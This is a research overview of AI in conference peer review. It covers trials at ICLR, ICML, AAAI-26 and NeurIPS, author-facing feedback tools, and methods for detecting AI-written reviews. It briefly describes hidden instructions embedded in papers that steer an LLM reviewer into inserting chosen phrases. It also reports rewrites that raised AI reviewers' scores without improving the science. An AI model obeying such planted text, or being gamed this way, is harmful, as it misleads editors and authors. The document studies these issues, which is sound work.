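ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of papers with none. Thakkar and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically significant. With about 7,700 papers in the first set and 3,850 in the second, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly -0.3 to 3.3 percentage points. The feedback may therefore have had no effect on acceptance, but the trial can't exclude an increase of three percentage points, or more than 200 extra acceptances among the 7,700 papers.

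All these differences may slightly underestimate the effect of the feedback, because the researchers randomised papers rather than reviewers. A reviewer with four papers could receive feedback on one review and apply the advice to another review in the control group.

### What recipients thought of the feedback

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 recipients and interviewed nine of them. On a seven-point scale with 4 as neutral, the recipients rated the feedback as slightly relevant (4.5) and were slightly willing to use such a tool again (4.5). Their rating of how constructive it was (3.9) was indistinguishable from neutral.

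Of the survey volunteers, 78% said they had meant to revise their review, and 57% said they had done so. The 57% is about twice the rate in the trial, so the volunteers were more responsive than the average recipient. More than half were at undergraduate or master's level. The reasons they gave are therefore more useful than the survey's percentages.

Reviewers who revised mostly added explanations or made their wording clearer. One reported "some language changes, but not my decisions." Another added two or three sentences to a 200-word review but still didn't find the tool very useful. Those who left their reviews alone usually found the feedback generic or redundant. One said that the AI had misread the suggestion in the review and asked for unhelpful additions. Another had recommended an extra experiment and explained why, and the AI advised also asking the authors why they had not done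 it.

More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. They may have been better at recognising poor advice, written reviews that needed less work, or been too sure of themselves. The correlation was weak (−0.30) and could also be due to chance, since Chen and colleagues had tested several other characteristics.

Reviewers felt free to reject the AI's suggestions, which is somewhat reassuring, but rejecting them was also the easiest option. The feedback arrived after they had submitted their reviews, and ignoring it took no effort. One interviewee refused on principle to go back to a finished draft. An area chair who receives an AI's criticism of a paper, by contrast, has to check the paper to reject the criticism responsibly.

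Other venues have continued this approach. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* describes a tool for reviewers of language-processing papers. The tool looks for ten common but weak criticisms, such as the method being too simple or the topic too niche. After a promising preliminary test on 700 human-labelled comments, the editors began a larger experiment in May 2026.

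### The two policies at ICML 2026

ICML tested rules about AI use instead of a particular tool. Its *conservative* policy barred reviewers from using LLMs, except incidentally in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Its *permissive* policy let reviewers ask an LLM to explain parts of the paper, find related work and polish a finished review, but not to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or draft the review. ICML recommended that reviewers first write down their judgment and three main reasons for it outside the LLM, then use the LLM to improve the wording.

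The permissive policy was thus meant to help reviewers read and write while leaving the judgment to them. The boundary was unclear in places. For example, 41% of surveyed reviewers under this policy had used an LLM to check technical correctness, which the policy did not explicitly allow or forbid. Many reviewers under each policy also broke its rules.

In their ICML study, Kim and colleagues ran two randomised comparisons. The first used the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy. They randomly moved 1,686 of these papers to the conservative policy and left the other 15,191 under the permissive one.

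The second comparison used reviewers who were willing to follow either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,008 of them to the conservative policy and 912 to the permissive policy. They then compared the two groups' reviews of each of the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group. This controls for differences between papers, though these reviewers may not have been typical of the conference's reviewers.

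| Outcome | Papers moved to the conservative policy | Papers kept under the permissive policy | Permissive minus conservative reviews of the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | not applicable |
| Score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 |
| Reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 |
| Area chair's rating of the review | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 |

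Only length clearly differed in both comparisons. The last row gives area chairs' ratings in standard deviations, adjusted for how strict each chair was. Area chairs, who could not see which policy a reviewer had followed, rated reviews of the permissive papers 0.08 higher, a very small difference but unlikely to be chance. The second comparison found no difference, but it had ratings for only 560 papers, and its interval, from −0.11 to 0.10, includes 0.08, so the two results are compatible.

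Length probably explains part of the higher rating. When Kim and colleagues adjusted for it, the difference fell from 0.08 to 0.04. If extra text raised ratings as much per word at ICML as it did in the padding experiment, 250 more characters would add about 0.04 standard deviations, a similar figure. The remaining difference is too small to matter much, and it might reflect a preference for the polished style of LLMs rather than better content.

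### What the null result rules out

Kim and colleagues randomised the policy on LLM use, not the use itself, so these results do not establish that LLMs have no effect on reviewers' scores. Some reviewers used an LLM although the policy forbade it, and others did not use one although the policy allowed it. The policy did not change whether these reviewers used an LLM, so comparing the policies does not measure how LLMs affected their reviews.

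Suppose using an LLM raises a reviewer's score by half a point. If the permissive policy leads only 13 more reviewers in every 100 to use one, the average score rises by just 0.065 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores runs from −0.067 to 0.071, so the trial could easily have missed this effect. In general,

*average effect per added user = difference in scores between policies ÷ difference in the share of reviewers using LLMs*

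The answer depends on how much the policy changed LLM use, and the two estimates of that change are very different. Kim and colleagues ran 1,000 reviews from the randomised groups through Pangram, an AI-text detector that estimates from wording whether AI wrote a text. They also asked reviewers in an anonymous survey whether they had used an LLM.

| Measure of LLM use | Conservative | Permissive | Difference | Effects on a user's score that remain possible |
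|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: review not classified as human-written | 51.8% | 64.6% | 13 points | −0.52 to 0.55 |
| Survey: reviewer reported any use | 22.5% | 91.5% | 69 points | −0.10 to 0.10 |

If the survey is right, LLM use changed the average score by at most about a tenth of a point, which would rarely matter. But if the detector is right, LLM use could have raised or lowered a user's score by more than half a point. If one of a paper's four reviews were affected this way, the paper's average would move by about 0.14 points, enough to affect a borderline paper. If all four were affected, the average would move by 0.55 points, about three-quarters of the standard deviation between papers.

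The calculation assumes that the policy affects scores only by changing LLM use, and not, for instance, by making reviewers under a ban feel watched. It also assumes that nobody uses an LLM because it is forbidden, and that one reviewer's use does not affect another's score. The last assumption is doubtful because reviewers of the same paper discuss it with each other, and any convergence in their scores would hide part of the effect. Even if all the assumptions hold, the result applies only to reviewers whose LLM use the policy changed. Someone who would use an LLM under any rule may rely on it much more heavily.

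The survey and the detector also measure different things. A reviewer who asks an LLM to explain a theorem and then writes the review unaided counts as a user in the survey but not in the detector's results. The range calculated from the detector's results is therefore valid only if LLM use affects scores only when it leaves traces in the text. The detector also makes mistakes. Its estimate of 13 points comes from a sample, so the true difference could plausibly be as low as 7, and an effect of a full point on scores would then still be possible.

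The 69-point figure is probably too high for this purpose because it comes from all survey respondents, including people who had chosen their policy. Someone who asks for a ban on LLMs is unlikely to have used one anyway. In the detector's results, the share of human-written reviews differed by 30 points between people who had chosen opposite policies, but by only about 10 points between people who had no preference and followed different policies. The true change in any LLM use among the randomised reviewers was therefore probably well below 69 points, which would make the largest possible effect larger than a tenth of a point.

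The comparison of whole papers gives a narrower range than the detector's row in the table. Its interval for the difference in scores is roughly −0.02 to 0.05, and the share of reviews the detector classed as human-written was 22 percentage points higher on papers moved to the conservative policy. Dividing 0.05 by 0.22, as before, gives a maximum effect of about 0.23 points. But moving a paper to the conservative policy also changed who reviewed it, because only reviewers under that policy could take it, and many of them had asked for that policy. If they are stricter or more lenient than other reviewers, this could hide an effect of LLMs.

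An average effect of zero can also hide changes that cancel out. LLMs might lead reviewers to raise the scores of well-written but mistaken papers and lower those of correct but awkwardly written ones. The average score and the acceptance rate would stay the same while the conference accepted worse papers. The trial is good evidence that allowing limited LLM use did not make reviewers noticeably more generous or harsh overall, but it does not show whether their judgments became more or less accurate.

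### Did reviewers check what the AI told them?

Kim and colleagues also asked reviewers who had used LLMs how carefully they had read and verified the output. Of the 656 who answered, 83.7% said "very carefully" or "extremely carefully", and a similar share said they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews. If these answers were accurate, most ICML reviewers who used an LLM were overseeing it properly.

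There are good reasons to doubt the survey answers. Only about 7% of reviewers took part. ICML had given its top award to 41% of the participants, compared with 25% of all reviewers, and the organisers excluded everyone they had caught breaking the LLM rules. People answered more than two months after the decisions came out. They also knew that ICML held them responsible for every word of their reviews, which makes it awkward to admit to carelessness, even anonymously.

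About 76% of users said that LLMs had reduced the time they spent, which fits poorly with how much checking they reported. Both could be true if, for example, an LLM saved an hour of reading and its answers took ten minutes to check. But Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reviewers using ChatGPT saved no time overall because checking its output took so much effort. One area chair at ICML gave the same reason for avoiding LLMs.

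The trial also gave little support to users' impressions of the benefits. About 76% of them believed that LLMs had improved their reviews, and 57% felt more confident in their evaluations. Yet the policy had almost no effect on area chairs' ratings or on the confidence that reviewers recorded. This does not prove the users wrong, since the policy may have changed few people's behaviour. But Kim and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. They also cite an experiment in which reviewers' confidence and self-reported expertise did not correlate with the quality of their reviews on objective criteria, such as the absence of false claims.

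"Carefully" can also mean different things. A reviewer who reads an LLM's explanation of a proof twice and finds it convincing may honestly report having verified it, without comparing it with the proof. People cannot report AI errors they failed to notice, so even honest answers would make checking look more successful than it was. A few respondents did describe losing control of their judgment, including one who reported sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment."

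### The NeurIPS 2026 experiment

The NeurIPS 2026 experiment could replace some of these self-reports with direct observation. NeurIPS assigned its three conditions (no LLM, free use or guided use) separately for each paper, so researchers can compare the same reviewer's work with and without help. The LLM was built into the reviewing website, which recorded everything reviewers typed and every reply they received. Area chairs assessed the reviews without knowing the condition. NeurIPS had not published any results by early December 2026.

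If the LLM's feedback wrongly stated that a proof was missing a step, researchers could use the records to check whether that claim appeared in the review. The ICML survey could not show this, because it relied on what reviewers remembered and were willing to admit. Experts would still have to read the papers to identify the LLM's false claims, which is slow work.

Some problems remain. Reviewers and authors had to agree to take part, so the participants may be unusually interested in AI. A reviewer in the unaided condition could use another LLM, and NeurIPS would have no record of it. A reviewer who learned a useful question from the guided LLM might also ask that question when reviewing the next paper alone. And if area chairs' assessments are the main measure of quality, longer reviews will have an advantage again.

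None of the trials at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS gave reviewers papers with known errors and counted how many they found with and without AI help. Such a trial would not have to be very large. If unaided reviewers caught a planted error 30% of the time, about the rate in the *BMJ* trial, and AI help raised this to 40%, about 350 reviews in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Together, the two groups would amount to less than 1% of the 90,822 reviews that ICML 2026 collected in its main track. The trial would need somewhat more reviews in practice, because reviews of the same paper are not independent. It would also need many different papers to avoid the weakness of Shah's experiment, which used only one.

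The main drawback is that, at three hours each, 700 reviews of deliberately flawed papers would take 2,100 hours from people who are already overworked. But if the conference also recorded the LLM's answers, it could distinguish a reviewer who was never warned about the error from one who dismissed the warning. More warnings from a better AI would help only the first reviewer.

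## Official AI reviews at conferences, and what participants thought of them

In the trials at ICLR and ICML, the organisers still expected people to write the reviews. In autumn 2025, AAAI went further and attached an AI review to all 22,977 papers that reached full review in the main track of its 2026 conference, AAAI-26. Each AI review was clearly labelled and appeared alongside the human reviews, but contained no score or recommendation. According to Biswas and colleagues, who built the system, no major conference had done this before with live submissions.

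AAAI-26 received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and needed over 28,000 people to handle them. The AI system finished all its reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with free credits. The AI reviews replaced no human reviewers, so they gave the committee more to read, although AAAI (2025) had announced the pilot partly as a way to make reviewing more efficient.

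### How the system wrote a review

GPT-5, the most capable OpenAI model available at the time, wrote each review in stages.

1. Other software converted the paper's PDF into structured text. In early tests the model had misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF, so it now received both versions.
2. The model ran its five checks in order, from the paper's story to its significance, using the results of the earlier ones in the later ones. It could run code when checking evaluations and correctness, and search the web when checking significance.
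3. It combined its findings into a draft with a summary, strengths, weaknesses and references.
4. It reread the draft against the paper and noted unsupported claims, factual mistakes and incomplete citations.
5. It revised the draft to fix these problems.

The same model thus made the criticisms and checked them. A second reading can catch a slip, but a model that has misinterpreted a proof may well repeat the error. The model also had instructions to ignore preprints (papers posted online before peer review) when it searched for related work. This spared authors from criticism for missing unreviewed papers, but machine learning results often appear as preprints months before publication, so the model could overlook the closest earlier work.

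### What people checked before release

The organisers first ran 30% of the papers through the five checks and inspected the output by hand before continuing. Once all the reviews were finished, a smaller model, o4-mini, screened them for offensive language, signs of bias, missing sections and anything that revealed the authors' identities. It also looked for signs of ethical problems or broken conference rules in the papers. Biswas and colleagues then read every review it flagged.

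In this screening, o4-mini could not check whether a criticism was correct because it did not have the paper. A polite, well-organised review that wrongly called a theorem false would have passed, and people read only the reviews that failed.

Biswas and colleagues also checked the citations in a random sample of 100 reviews. Among 1,356 citations, they found one mistake, a real paper credited to the wrong venue, and no invented references. They did not check whether the cited papers supported the points the AI cited them for.

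The organisers left participants to check the criticisms. Reviewers could comment on an AI review, and the organisers could regenerate or remove it. Asked in AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) who is responsible when an AI review is wrong or harmful, the organisers reply that people make all the decisions and that senior program committee members must exclude harmful content. That rule works better for insults than for plausible mistakes about an experiment.

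### Who saw the AI review, and when

AAAI reviews papers in two phases. In the first, each paper had two human reviews and the AI review. A senior program committee member, a role much like an ICML area chair, read all three and recommended whether the paper should continue to the second phase. According to AAAI's instructions to reviewers, these recommendations were due five days after the human reviews. Papers that continued received more human reviews, and their authors could then reply to every review, including the AI review.

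Ordinary reviewers and authors did not see the AI review during the first phase. If the paper was rejected in that phase, they saw it only when the decision came out. So neither the authors, who knew the paper best, nor the two reviewers, who had just read it, had a chance to point out a false alarm before it could influence the rejection. Only the senior committee member and the area chair could catch the mistake in time, and they may not have read the paper closely.

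Authors had more protection in the second phase, because reviewers could read their replies to the AI reviews before discussing the papers. At the end of the discussion, senior committee members and area chairs also received an AI-generated summary of where the reviews agreed and differed. An overseer who relied on this summary would be using an AI's account of a discussion that was partly about another AI's criticisms.

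### What participants thought of the reviews

Biswas and colleagues invited authors and committee members to rate individual human and AI reviews, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about a review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. The table gives the five largest advantages and the three disadvantages.

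| Statement about the review | Average for AI reviews minus average for human reviews |
|---|---|
| Accurately identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raised points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Gave useful suggestions on presentation | +0.54 |
| Gave useful suggestions on research design | +0.49 |
| Was thorough | +0.48 |
| Made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |
| Made technical errors of its own | 0.22 worse |
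| Overemphasised minor issues | 0.38 worse |

Respondents thus thought the AI was better at finding technical errors but also more likely to make them. The scientists who rated individual criticisms for Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. The AI reviews were useful according to 53.9% of respondents, while 20.2% did not find them useful. A larger share, 61.5%, expected such reviews to be useful in future.

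In 320 written comments, respondents most often praised the AI for turning criticisms into specific advice on revision. They complained most often that it judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Some worried that AI reviews could mislead the people making decisions, or that authors would start tailoring their papers to AI reviewers.

These ratings are opinions, and nobody checked them against a list of the papers' real errors. A committee member who has not checked a proof may credit the AI for a convincing but false objection to it. The AI reviews' advantage in thoroughness is especially doubtful, because many respondents found them too long and people tend to rate longer reviews as more complete.

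The respondents were also a small, self-selected group. Authors rated the AI review in only 575 responses, covering at most 2.5% of the papers. Both enthusiasts and angry authors had a reason to take part, so the direction of any bias is hard to tell. Most respondents (57.8%) said that before seeing any AI reviews, they had expected them to be useful.

Authors had a particular reason to like the AI review, because it could not recommend rejecting their paper. Goldberg and colleagues had found at NeurIPS that authors rated favourable reviews well above unfavourable ones. Authors at AAAI-26 preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, which would be expected if some authors rated human reviews lower for giving their papers low scores. This is probably not the whole explanation, since authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough than the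 human ones.

The overall averages also mix authors and committee members in different proportions. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rated every review half a point lower than committee members did, AI reviews would average 0.18 points higher than human reviews of the same quality. A gap that size could not explain the largest differences in the table, but it would matter for the smaller ones.

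### Why so few reviewers changed their minds

Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not.

Part of the reason is that ordinary reviewers, who gave 91% of the committee's responses about AI reviews, had already written their own reviews when they first saw the AI's. If the paper had failed in the first phase, they could no longer influence the decision. AAAI also sent the questionnaire when it released the reviews, so some people may have answered before the rebuttal and discussion, when reviewers often revise their scores. The 13.8% is therefore a poor measure of how much the AI influenced senior committee members, who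 saw its reviews before making their first recommendations.

Timing aside, the low figure could reflect good oversight. Reviewers who had read the paper might have checked the AI's objections, found them wrong or unimportant, and kept their original judgment. It could equally mean that reviewers only skimmed a long document from a source they distrusted. Or the AI review may have contained nothing that affected their verdict. A reviewer who already wants to reject a paper for its weak experiments has no reason to change that verdict after learning that a proof also contains a mistake.

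Judging by the other answers, reviewers probably thought the AI had something to add. If the same people answered both questions, at least 32% credited the AI with a hard-to-catch concern but did not say it had changed their evaluation. Some probably considered the concern too minor to matter, which would fit the complaint about minor issues. Others may have believed the AI was right but not bothered to revise their review.

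To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know which of the AI's criticisms were correct. Suppose that across 100 reviews the AI raises 14 serious objections that are right and 14 that are wrong, each in a different review. Reviewers who accept only the right ones would change their minds in 14% of reviews, and so would reviewers who accept only the wrong ones. The survey would therefore give the same result for perfect oversight as for the worst possible oversight.

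AAAI also gave an AI review to every paper, so it had no comparison group for testing whether the reviews changed decisions. A future pilot could withhold the AI review from the committee for a random half of the papers and compare the results.

### Reading the AI review after forming an opinion

For its 2027 conference, AAAI has continued the pilot with a revised system. Ordinary reviewers again see the AI review only after submitting their own. The organisers of the Alignment journal, a planned journal for AI alignment research, expect to follow the same order so that reviewers do not anchor on the AI's opinion. They accept that this may waste some time, because a reviewer might have wanted to address a problem the AI had already found.

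They also doubt that a journal should spend much effort on reports that reviewers could get from their own chatbots. Specialised services charge around $30 per report, and the organisers plan to ask reviewers whether these reports are noticeably better. Even if the text is no better, an official review has an advantage over a private one because everyone knows an AI wrote it and the authors can respond to it.

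The journal's organisers also describe a more hands-on experiment at *NEJM AI*, a medical journal about AI. Its editors used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as extra reviewers for clinical trials, but only for manuscripts that several editors already thought likely to be accepted. The models found problems that some human reviewers had missed, such as implausible justifications for the number of patients. The editors then questioned the models at length about the statistics. A conference with 22,977 papers could hardly give each AI review that much attention.

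### AI feedback that only authors see

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which did well at finding known errors in mathematics papers, has mostly been used by authors before they submit. Google researchers offered it to STOC 2026 authors in November 2025 and to ICML 2026 authors in January 2026. The feedback was private, so reviewers and area chairs never saw it.

This arrangement makes the AI much easier to oversee. Authors who read that Lemma 4 fails when a variable is zero know what the lemma is for, where they use it and whether they have already excluded that case. They can often dismiss a false alarm in minutes, while an area chair might need an hour to understand the lemma. Authors also want to find a real error before the reviewers do, and no decision depends on the AI's opinion.

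Jayaram and colleagues report the following results from surveys of the authors.

| | STOC 2026 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 124 | 733 |
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Feedback mostly or entirely grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| PAT found substantial gaps in the theory | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments because of PAT | not reported | 31% |

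The third and fourth rows are the most informative about oversight. More than a third of the ICML respondents, and nearly half of those at STOC, did not consider the feedback mostly factual, yet almost everyone wanted to use the tool again. Unreliable feedback can be valuable to people who can easily tell when it is wrong. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) attributes the result to the respondents' expertise, which let them filter out the AI's mistakes and keep the useful points.

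The benefits were sometimes large. One author described an "embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months" and had to change or add seven or eight pages of technical material. ICML respondents reported substantial gaps, meaning ones that took more than an hour to fix, three times as often as STOC respondents did. This may be because authors at a machine learning conference check their proofs less rigorously than theoretical computer scientists do. The ICML version of PAT was also newer and covered more kinds of problem.

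The exact level of satisfaction is uncertain. In *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report that 73.3% of 869 respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, compared with 90.7% of 733 in the table. The extra respondents cannot explain the gap. If the 733 were among the 869, at least 76.5% of the larger group would have found the feedback helpful, even if none of the others did. The two accounts probably grouped the answers differently.

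The 869 responses came from a program that covered about 4,500 papers, and satisfied authors may have been more willing to answer a survey from the tool's developers. Authors' reports can also be wrong or incomplete, because an author who dismisses a correct criticism will remember it as a false alarm, and nobody reports a flaw that both the author and PAT missed.

Jayaram and colleagues warn that if AI helps authors remove a paper's obvious problems, the paper may look stronger than it is, and reviewers will have to work harder to find the remaining ones. ICLR and NeurIPS seem willing to take this risk. Both have since offered PAT to their authors, and NeurIPS also keeps the feedback out of its review process.

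### The dispute over official AI reviews

ICML 2026 published two position papers that disagree about the use of AI in peer review. Wei and colleagues argue that the machine learning community must build AI into peer review, while Baumann and colleagues argue that current AI systems should not produce reviews. But neither group wants AI to decide which papers to accept.

Wei and colleagues think the supply of qualified reviewers cannot keep up with the growth in submissions. They want AI to check reviewers' factual claims against the literature, grade draft reviews for vagueness, and show area chairs which concerns a paper's authors have not answered. They also want conferences to record why a reviewer changed a score and which part of a rebuttal settled which concern. They argue that without such records, AI can learn to imitate how reviews sound without learning the reasoning behind good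 ones.

The growth in submissions is a good reason to change something, but a weaker reason to add AI reviews to the human ones, as AAAI did. An additional review takes time to read, and a conference saves reviewers' time only if AI reviews replace some of the human ones. Jayaram and colleagues discuss using AI for two of a paper's four reviews or, at the extreme, all four, with a human area chair making the decision. They acknowledge that this could greatly increase the risk of an AI's false claims affecting decisions, but they expect conferences to move gradually towards using AI as a technical reviewer under human supervision.

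Baumann and colleagues set two minimum conditions for automated reviewing. AI reviewers must preserve the variety of opinion among human reviewers, and authors must not be able to raise their scores without improving the science. They consider the first condition unmet because AI reviews resemble one another too closely. To test the second, they gave an LLM 60 ICLR papers with their AI reviews and asked it to rewrite the papers without running new experiments. Rewriting a paper cost about 25 cents. The AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models.

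The rewritten papers contained more cautious words, such as "may", and more emphatic ones, such as "robust". Most of the more substantial changes were interpretations that the experiments did not support. Some rewrites may have made papers clearer, which would justify a slightly higher score for presentation. Polished writing may sway human reviewers too. The result is still a strong argument against letting AI scores influence decisions. It applies less directly to AAAI's AI reviews, which had no scores, although a rewrite might also have made the comments in those reviews more favourable.

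Baumann and colleagues want conferences to meet three conditions before using AI reviews at scale: test the system against manipulation, show that it raises few false alarms, and publish its instructions. AAAI tested its system on adversarial papers and on papers written to contain errors, but the benchmark that Biswas and colleagues published did not measure false alarms. Biswas and colleagues also kept the exact instructions secret so that authors could not tailor papers to them. Openness therefore partly conflicts with resistance to manipulation. A conference could reduce the conflict by giving the instructions to independent auditors, or by publishing them after the decisions and changing them the next year.

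Another position paper, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, shifts attention from who writes a review to how much power it has. Its argument is that novelty and significance have no reliable ground truth when a conference makes its decisions, so nobody can confirm that a better AI reviewer judges them correctly. Training on past reviews doesn't solve this, because those reviews came from people with the same problem. The proposal has four parts:

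- A reviewer who criticises a paper should not also be the one who turns that criticism into a recommendation.
- Someone else should check important judgments for clarity and evidence before they influence the decision.
- Authors and others should be able to challenge a judgment and have it reversed.
- Poorly supported reviews that affected a decision should stay on record.

AAAI's pilot met the first condition for its AI reviews, since they made no recommendations. It met the third only for papers that reached the second phase. The second condition would take the most work to meet. If checking an AI review took half an hour, checking all 22,977 would have taken almost 11,500 hours. A conference could check only the criticisms that might change a decision, but someone would first have to identify them. The argument about missing ground truth is weaker for technical errors than for judgments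 of significance, because a valid counterexample disproves a theorem no matter who found it.

Researchers are divided on official AI reviews. In the ICML survey by Kim and colleagues, 53.9% of 1,457 respondents supported some kind of pilot with clearly labelled AI reviews alongside human ones, 29.9% opposed it and 16.1% were unsure. Only 22.2% wanted AI reviews for all submissions, as at AAAI, while 31.7% wanted them only for authors who asked. Baumann and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews. Opinion may have changed since then, but people may also accept a pilot more readily than a permanent policy.

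EMNLP, a conference on language processing, chose a more cautious experiment for 2026. According to Baumann and colleagues, participating authors receive an AI review only after the rebuttal period and then rate its accuracy and relevance. The review plays no part in the decision, so a wrongly flagged problem cannot cause a paper to be rejected. Authors can recognise a misreading of their own paper more easily than a committee member could, but they may be reluctant to admit that an unwelcome criticism is right.

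## Detecting reviews written by AI

AAAI labelled its AI reviews, so readers knew an AI had written them, but an area chair gets no such warning when a reviewer submits an LLM's review under their own name.

Conferences have three ways of looking for reviews written by AI. Word frequencies across thousands of reviews show roughly how much of the text AI produced. An AI-text detector classifies a single review from its wording. A hidden-instruction watermark is text in a paper's file, invisible to human readers, that leads an LLM to put chosen phrases in its review. Those phrases can be nearly certain evidence that the reviewer used an LLM.

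### Estimating AI use across thousands of reviews

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some adjectives became much more common in conference reviews. A sentence in an ICLR 2024 review was about 35 times as likely as before to contain "meticulous", 11 times as likely to contain "intricate" and 10 times as likely to contain "commendable". *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* used this shift to estimate how much review text LLMs had written or substantially changed.

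The researchers collected reviews from before ChatGPT and had an LLM review the same kinds of paper. They counted how often each adjective appeared in the human and the AI sentences, then looked for the mixture of the two that best matched the new reviews. For a single word, the calculation is

*frequency in new reviews = (1 − α) × frequency in human text + α × frequency in AI text*

where α is the AI share. If "commendable" appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences, 21 of every 1,000 AI sentences and 3 of every 1,000 sentences in the new reviews, then α is 10%, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 21 = 3.

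The full method combines all the adjectives. In tests on mixtures with a known AI share, its estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share. For reviews written in 2023, it estimated an AI share of 6.5% at CoRL, a robotics conference, 9.1% at NeurIPS, 10.6% at ICLR and 16.9% at EMNLP. It also estimated 1.6% to 2.4% for reviews written before ChatGPT at the first three conferences, so a small part of each estimate is probably error. Reviews for *Nature* and its sister journals showed no significant increase in AI share.

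Correcting typos and grammar with ChatGPT barely changed the estimate. But when the researchers had an LLM expand a short outline into a full review, the method counted nearly all of the text as AI-written. The estimates therefore include reviews by people who had read the paper and written down their main points before using an LLM.

The method also cannot identify which reviewers used AI. In the example above, people wrote 0.9 of every 3 sentences that contain "commendable", so 30% of accusations based on that word would be false, even though the estimate for the whole collection is exactly right.

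### Classifying a single review

A conference needs evidence about a specific review before it can act against the reviewer. Some detectors use a language model to measure how predictable the wording is, since LLMs tend to produce predictable text. Others learn the difference from many examples of human and AI writing.

Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, tested 18 freely available detectors. They collected 788,984 reviews, half written by humans and half generated by AI, and used human reviews from before ChatGPT for the main tests. They set each detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag only a small, fixed share of human reviews. At those thresholds, most detectors caught very few AI reviews. The best was Binoculars, which relies on how predictable the text is.

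Yu and colleagues also built a detector, Anchor, that uses the paper under review, which a conference already has. Anchor has an LLM review the paper, then measures how close in meaning the suspect review is to the LLM's review. The table gives the share of AI reviews that each detector caught.

| Detector | Human reviews wrongly flagged (target) | GPT-4o reviews caught | Claude 3.5 Sonnet reviews caught | Gemini 1.5 Pro reviews caught |
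|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.1% | 17.1% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| Anchor | 0.1% | 63.5% | 59.6% | 59.7% |
| Binoculars | 1% | 45.2% | 77.0% | 85.5% |
| Anchor | 1% | 88.8% | 81.8% | 86.5% |

Commercial detectors now do better. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested two of them, Pangram and GPTZero, with more recent LLMs and a wider range of prompts. Pangram identified 98.3% of fully AI-generated reviews and GPTZero 95.8%. Pangram flagged none of the purely human reviews as AI, and GPTZero flagged 1%.

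The human reviews were written in 2017 or earlier, so no LLM had helped with them. However, developers may have trained the detectors on these same public reviews, so the error rates for new human reviews could be higher. With that caveat, commercial detectors are good at distinguishing reviews written entirely by an LLM from those written entirely by a person.

### Reviews that people write and AI polishes

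Many reviews fall between these extremes. ICLR 2026 and several other venues let reviewers use an LLM to improve their grammar and wording, as long as the content is their own. To test whether a conference could enforce such a rule, Saha and colleagues had LLMs contribute to reviews to different degrees. The detectors labeled each review "AI", "mixed" or "human", and the table shows how often the label was "AI".

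| How the review was made | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it alone | 0% | 1.0% |
| A person wrote it and an LLM polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| An LLM expanded a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| An LLM wrote it from the paper and the reviewing guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |

A reviewer who follows the rules by using an LLM only to polish a review has about a 3% chance of being wrongly flagged as having had an LLM write all of it. The risk depends on the LLM used. Pangram misclassified 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished by Qwen-3-30B.

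A ban on all LLM use avoids this injustice, since polishing would also break the rules. But Pangram classed 74.7% of the polished reviews as human, so most people who broke the ban only by polishing would go undetected. Saha and colleagues conclude that a complete ban is easier to enforce than a rule that allows only polishing.

LLMs also sometimes add criticisms when a reviewer asks only for better wording. This happened more often when the reviewer attached the paper, did not tell the LLM to preserve the content, or set a word limit longer than the draft. Pangram classed around 20% of the reviews from such requests as AI. A reviewer who meant to follow the rules could therefore submit an LLM's criticism without noticing, and classing that review as AI would be partly correct.

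Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern when GPT-4o edited human reviews. At the strictest threshold, Anchor flagged less than 2% of reviews after minimal, moderate or extensive editing, but 60.8% after maximum editing. They also had an LLM reduce human reviews to bullet points and write new reviews from those points. Anchor flagged 5.8% of these, whereas in the other study Pangram labelled over 90% of the expanded reviews as AI.

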